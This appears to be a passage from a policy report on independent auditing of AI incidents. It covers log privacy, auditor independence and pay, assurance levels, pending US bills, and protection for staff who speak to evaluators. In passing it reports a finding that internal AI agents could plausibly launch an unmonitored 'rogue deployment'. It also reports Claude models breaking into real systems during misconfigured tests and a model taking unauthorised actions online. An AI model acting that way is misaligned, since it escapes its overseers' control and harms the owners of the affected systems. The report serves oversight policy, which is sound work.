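### Privacy, trade secrets and security

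Companies have legitimate reasons to limit what auditors see. The most important is privacy, because the people in the logs have not agreed to let an outsider read their conversations. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the newspaper of invading users' privacy, and handing over 20 million conversations is a large intrusion. Removing names doesn't fully solve the problem, because people often describe their illnesses, jobs and families in enough detail for someone to recognise them.

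Stein concluded that the court had adequately protected users by limiting the number of logs, having OpenAI remove identifying details and restricting how the publishers could use the material. The publishers can search the logs but may not copy or print irrelevant ones, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026).

A small random sample is much less intrusive. The insurance auditor read 2,000 of a million conversations, or 0.2%, which was enough to refute the insurer's figure. Rare harms require larger samples, so an auditor studying them has to accept either more intrusion or a less certain answer.

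Secure query systems can ease that trade-off. The auditor writes a program, the company runs it on its own computers under supervision, and only the results leave. The program can go through a million conversations without anyone reading most of them. This suits the publishers' case quite well, since they know the exact wording of their articles, but the insurer's less well, because bad advice can take many forms. In either case, the auditor should also read a random sample of the conversations the program did not flag, to find out how much it misses.

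Redaction works only if it leaves the auditor enough information to investigate the incident. An insurer could replace a name with the label "customer name", but if it also removed dates and policy terms, the auditor couldn't tell whether its AI's advice was wrong. A company should give a reason for each category of redaction, and someone independent should compare a random sample of redacted records with the originals. A few hundred checks would quickly reveal a redaction tool that removes ordinary words.

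Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold logs than to withhold source code or weights. A customer's question and the assistant's answer are hardly secret, since the customer has already seen both. The assistant's standing instructions might be secret, but an auditor can read them on the company's premises and describe the relevant part without publishing the wording.

Security is a better reason for caution, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators on-site access or specially built interfaces, so that the weights never leave the developer's control. An auditor can also delay publishing the details of a flaw until the company has fixed it.

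How well on-site access works depends heavily on who controls the site. OpenAI let the News Plaintiffs, a group of publishers, inspect its training data in San Francisco on laptops it supplied. The plaintiffs say that there were nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and that OpenAI stopped running searches and refused to install some of their software. They also say OpenAI's engineers later erased programs and search results from one of the machines. METR's visits to OpenAI went much better, but METR was there at the company's invitation. When a company is reluctant, a neutral technician should run the machines and record every interruption.

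Some companies will still refuse to hand over records, or will have lost them. The publishers want the court to draw an adverse inference, which means counting missing evidence against the party that should have supplied it. They are asking the court to find that the full logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying. US federal courts can draw such an inference from lost electronic records only if the party that lost them intended to deprive the other side of them. Intent is hard to prove, and the judge in the Key Largo case did not find enough evidence of it against Tesla.

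An auditor doesn't instruct a jury and doesn't need to prove intent. If the insurer refused to let anyone sample its million unflagged conversations, the auditor could report that the figure of 12 came entirely from the insurer's keyword search, and that the insurer had blocked the obvious way to check it.

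## How auditors are appointed, paid and allowed to publish

An auditor who is refused access needs to be free to say so publicly. That freedom depends largely on who chose the auditor, who pays and who can edit the report. The table compares four arrangements. No established system accredits firms to audit AI incidents, so the third row is based on current proposals and the practice of financial auditors.

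| Arrangement | Who chooses the case | Who pays | Who controls publication | Who must reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-appointed monitor, such as Airwars | The monitor | Donors | The monitor | Nobody |
| Invited evaluator, such as METR at OpenAI | The company, by inviting the evaluator and agreeing the questions | The evaluator's donors; the company may lend its models | The evaluator, but the company can remove non-public information | The company, as far as it has agreed to |
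| Accredited audit firm | A law or contract sets the scope, and the company usually picks the firm | Usually the company | The firm, though the public may see only a summary | The company, or the firm may refuse to vouch for it |
| Public investigator, such as a transport accident board | The board, within its legal remit | Taxpayers | The board | Anyone who receives a subpoena |

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an example of the last arrangement. It investigates civil aviation accidents and a small number of road crashes, and publishes its own conclusions about their causes. It cannot fine anyone, and US law bars the use of its conclusions as evidence in damages suits. Companies may therefore speak more freely to the board, but victims have to prove their case with other evidence.

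The NTSB relies on engineers from the companies involved, who join an investigation as "parties" and agree not to release information before the board does. In 2018 it removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because Tesla had released information too early. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. The investigation continued without Tesla, whereas METR's would probably have ended if it had fallen out with OpenAI.

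An invited evaluator can still publish unwelcome findings. In spring 2026 METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" that would run without human knowledge. But METR cannot make any company take part, and xAI, the maker of Grok, was not among the four.

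Legal powers don't solve every access problem either. The Dutch Safety Board turned down the Hawija inquiry because the law did not allow it to take the case, and the NTSB would have no power over an insurer's chatbot.

### What holds self-appointed monitors to account

Airwars has no appointing body that could dismiss it for poor work. Casualty recorders do have written professional rules, the Standards for Casualty Recording. Recorders from many countries began discussing them in London in 2011 and published them in November 2016, after consulting the International Committee of the Red Cross, UN officials, the International Criminal Court and others. Every Casualty Counts' *Ten years of the Standards for Casualty Recording* describes 58 standards under five themes: organisational transparency, methodology, definitions and categorisation, security, and publication and sharing. Five principles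 apply to all of them: do no harm, transparency, inclusiveness, consistency and responsibility.

ICRC's *Standards for Casualty Recording* notes that the standards can also help outside users of casualty data judge how reliable a recorder's data is. These users can treat the five themes as a checklist, asking who runs the monitor, whom it counts as a civilian and how it protects its witnesses.

Compliance with the standards is voluntary, and no regulator can remove a bad recorder from a register. Every Casualty Counts, which coordinates a network of recorders, helps its members apply the standards. *Practitioner Conformance with the Standards for Casualty Recording* (2020), published under the organisation's earlier name, Every Casualty Worldwide, examined how well recorders were meeting them. The study is useful, but the organisation had helped write the standards and supports the groups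 it was scoring.

Published sources are probably a stronger check. Anyone who doubts an Airwars entry can open the archived posts and send a correction, and Airwars has lowered its counts before. Recorders must withhold details that would endanger a witness, because the standards put "do no harm" alongside transparency. They can still publish a good deal. The ICRC (2016) cites Iraq Body Count and the Israeli group B'Tselem as recorders that publish detailed individual records.

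Checking sources can expose events that a partisan monitor invents, as it did with the drone strikes Press TV reported in Somalia, but it is less effective at exposing omissions. Every entry in an archive can be accurate even if the archive leaves out one side's victims. Readers should therefore check whether a monitor records harm by every party. An AI monitor that collected only the failures of its funder's competitors would have the same fault, and the evidence linked to its entries would not reveal it.

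A self-appointed monitor can investigate any case it chooses, if someone funds the work. Donors have limited influence over a death count that lists its sources, but their funding affects how many incidents get counted, as Airwars' backlog of Gaza incidents suggests.

### Four levels of assurance

Financial auditors report what they found and how much confidence their work supports. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AI developers, with four AI Assurance Levels. A higher level means more time, deeper access and less reliance on the company's word. The costs and dates in the table are rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the two highest levels assume heavy investment.

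| Level | Time and access | What it could miss | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model and a few internal documents | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2: moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud, or problems in areas nobody sampled | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
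| 3: high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several audit teams, unannounced inspections and tamper-evident logs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

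Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of frontier models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in seeing demand for audits grow.

A level 1 audit would rarely settle a dispute over an incident, because auditors at that level largely take the company's word, which is what they need to test in a dispute. At level 2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. An auditor who assumed the same of the Dutch ministry might well have believed its claim that it had overwritten the Hawija footage.

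The levels also describe confidence in a company's overall safety practices, so a good result is weak evidence about any single event. The access listed for level 2 includes samples of training and testing logs and information about past incidents, but not customers' conversations, which were the decisive evidence against the travel insurer's figure.

The proposal's warning about what Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness" does apply directly to incidents. Auditors can correctly find that a company's best-known product is well controlled but miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. An audit of ChatGPT alone could have missed such a system at OpenAI, because most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on an internal research model.

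### Who should pay the auditor

Brundage and colleagues would ban lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and require audit firms to keep consulting separate from auditing. They would also require waiting periods for people who move between audit firms and the companies they audit, and public disclosure of conflicts of interest. Similar rules exist in finance, where regulators learned from failures such as Enron's. The energy company, which collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work.

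A firm should also avoid depending on one client. Other fields often consider a client too important once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. These limits would be hard to apply to audits of the largest AI developers because there are so few of them. A firm that audited six companies for equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each, above both limits. It would need more than ten such clients, or substantial other work, to bring each client's share below 10%.

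An auditor's pay should never depend on the result of the audit. Brundage and colleagues call this rule insufficient, because an auditor may still soften a finding to be hired again. They want progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them directly dependent on the companies they audit.

Pollution audits in Gujarat, India, provide good evidence that such changes can work. Factories there used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the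 improvement came from the method of payment. AI audits involve more judgement than reading a pollution meter, which makes them harder to recheck.

Control over the report's text matters as much as payment. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors and respond to draft findings, and would record its objections so that readers could see how the auditor dealt with them. Readers of METR's report know that OpenAI suggested changes to emphasis and tone, but not which changes METR made as a result. A published list of OpenAI's comments, with any secrets removed, would show them.

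### What to infer when a company refuses

Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with arbitration if the company objects. They cite financial auditing standards as a precedent, but those standards are somewhat milder than "adverse inference" suggests. A financial auditor who can't get important records normally qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, rather than concluding that the accounts are false.

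How much a refusal should count depends on how often companies with nothing to hide also refuse. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that an insurer's figure is right or wrong. If companies with wrong figures refuse 60% of the time and companies with right figures refuse 30% of the time, the probability that the figure is wrong after a refusal is:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.67

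If the auditor offers to work on the insurer's premises, read only a random sample and copy nothing, most of the innocent reasons for refusing disappear. If companies with wrong figures still refuse half the time, and those with correct figures only a tenth of the time, the probability that a refusing company's figures are wrong rises to 0.83. An auditor should therefore offer the least intrusive check that would work before treating a refusal as evidence.

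Nobody has measured these rates for AI companies, so an auditor would have to guess. Records that a company withholds can also turn out to favour it, as most of Tesla's robotaxi narratives did. It seems safer to report the refusal, say which claim it leaves unconfirmed, and draw an adverse inference only when the company has turned down a reasonable alternative.

### The proposals in Washington

The Hugging Face break-in increased the pressure on Congress, but Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would require large developers to report safety incidents, submit to outside audits and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Private "independent verification organisations" would conduct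 the audits, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would supervise them. The draft would also give CAISI $100 million a year, according to the Institute for Law and AI.

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of that draft as the FRONTIER Act, according to the LessWrong forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The same day, other House members responded to the break-in with a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

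None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The table compares the three main bills, the White House's voluntary agreement with companies, and a draft that Anthropic has been showing to lawmakers.

| Proposal | Status | Who checks | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary pledges by six companies | An auditor each company hires | No binding power over the audit |
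| FRONTIER Act, revised | House bill | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Independent verification organisations | Require approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and block models |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Block a model only for certain imminent, very large risks |

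*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act the toughest of the three bills. The Act is also the only one with formal backing from both parties, since Obernolte has not signed up to the revised FRONTIER Act. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before public release, which matters because the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test. The bill's outline also includes mandatory incident reports (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

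Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment is "not contingent on the evaluations' results", a rule that Brundage and colleagues consider insufficient. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic calls the proposals "sensible policies". Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

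The White House accord will take effect soonest. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Brundage and colleagues had hoped to see progress that year away from companies hiring and paying their own auditors.

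These proposals mostly concern testing models and stopping dangerous ones. Investigating an incident is different because someone has to secure the evidence, hear from the people harmed and publish a finding on the cause. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited the summer's incidents and said that audits of AI models must be "both mandatory and conducted independently", but they did not ask for a permanent body to investigate incidents. In October the White House's AI task force told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but a company's report is only the first account of what happened.

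The three bills also focus on the developers of the most advanced models. They would do little for the travel insurer's customers, whose bad advice may have come from an outdated document the insurer supplied.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Government evaluators permanently stationed inside a company would not need an invitation, and the company could not replace them after a critical report. They could also start collecting short-lived evidence on the day of an incident, whereas METR arrived at OpenAI after the attack had ended. Senator Adam Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, called "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" one of the most promising ideas he had heard (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

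Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may start to see things the company's way. This has happened in banking, where US supervisors have long worked inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia professor, to review its supervision. His 2009 report found that supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce the risk, but each would need time to learn an unfamiliar system.

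Public bodies are also vulnerable to political pressure. The Pentagon's cuts to its civilian protection staff show how quickly officials can empty an internal office without formally closing it. A separate agency is better protected, but not completely. In May 2025 the White House removed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, before the end of his term. The same month, the House passed a bill that would have abolished the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US financial auditors, but the Senate dropped the provision. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could face the same threat.

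Donor-funded monitors are worth keeping even if Congress creates an official investigator, because they are much harder for a government to abolish.

### Auditors as a security risk

An auditor with deep access also becomes a target for attackers. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had used AI to write the app that controlled the agents, and a flaw in the app silently turned off the login. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its API key (the code that gives software access to a model) and got it.

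Over the next three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of publicly available AI models, which a developer had let METR use for free. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use models heavily and the key had no spending limit.

In May, hackers who seemed to want access to advanced models probed METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database of unpublished evaluation data, including some sensitive outputs that should not have been stored there. An independent researcher reported the flaw. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR (2026) found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or seen any non-public data.

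METR's statement is an incident claim made by the party involved. METR hired the security consultants who checked its findings on the March theft, and it showed the statement to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes. It still deserves credit for publishing a detailed account that includes embarrassing mistakes. But an auditor that wants companies to accept outside checks should accept them too, preferably from someone it has not hired.

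Evaluators can also cause harm with the models they test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as such tests often require. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

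OpenAI has said that it will review the conditions it sets for outside tests, including internet access, isolation and when a test must stop. Such conditions are reasonable for a test of hacking ability, but they would be a poor reason to refuse an incident auditor who only needs to read logs, since reading logs can't cause an attack. Having the auditor read them on site would also limit the risk of a leak.

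### Staff who talk to auditors

Auditors need employees to tell them which records exist and which official explanations are wrong. A dispute at OpenAI shows how risky this can be for employees. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

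The three reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

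Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Both sides could be partly right, if the researchers acted in good faith but shared something the policy did not allow. To settle it, someone independent would need to see the policy, the messages to METR and what managers had previously allowed. Whoever is right, other researchers who aren't sure what they may share will probably say less to the next evaluator.

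Existing law gives such employees little help. California's SB 53 protects certain staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR. The draft Great American AI Act might go further, but a right to speak to regulators would not automatically include a right to speak to an auditor the company had invited.

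An audit agreement could deal with much of this in advance by naming the subjects that staff may discuss, letting them speak to the auditor without a manager present, and requiring the company to explain any dismissal of a witness to an independent arbitrator. If staff had to route every answer through the legal department, the interviews would add little to the written records. The agreement should also let the company protect real secrets, such as model weights or a customer's medical details.

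### Should every referral get an answer?

Airwars refers incidents to the US military, which assesses them under its own policy and sometimes takes years. AI companies generally have no duty to answer an outside monitor. A law could require them to give a reasoned reply to each referral by a fixed deadline.

US transport law has a narrow precedent for requiring a response to safety recommendations. When the NTSB sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary has 90 days to say in writing whether the department will adopt it, and must give reasons for any refusal. Companies have no such duty. In 2017 the board asked six carmakers to restrict their driver-assistance software to the conditions it was designed for. Five replied, but in February 2020 the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said Tesla had not answered after 881 days. The Key Largo crash happened during that time, though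 a reply alone would not have prevented it.

The best argument for such a duty is that outsiders can check the reasons given. If the US military had said it had looked for the Mosul funeral strike only near a cemetery, local people could have corrected the mistake. If companies had to answer, outsiders could also calculate what share of referrals each one accepts.

Companies would object to the number of referrals. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 698 incidents from X over six months, or about 116 a month across all developers. If each took two days to investigate, about 11 full-time staff could handle them, at trivial cost to the industry. But a legal duty would attract far more referrals, and people could use AI to generate thousands of false ones. The duty should therefore apply only to referrals that identify the system and approximate date and include some evidence, such as a conversation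 ID.

A company could use even that limit as an excuse. The US military closed many allegations of civilian harm for lack of detail. A company that wants more information should have to say exactly what is missing and give the monitor another chance to provide it.

A more serious objection is that lawyers would write the answers. A company that expects a lawsuit will admit as little as possible, and identical denials would be no more useful than no answer. Congress could bar the answers from use in damages suits, as it has done with the NTSB's conclusions, and companies might then be more candid. But barring them would be unfair to victims, who may never get any other statement from the company.

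On balance, a limited duty seems worthwhile, provided the law defines what counts as a reason. A company that found no matching conversation should have to say which systems and dates it searched and whether any logs for that period were missing, not just that it "found no evidence".
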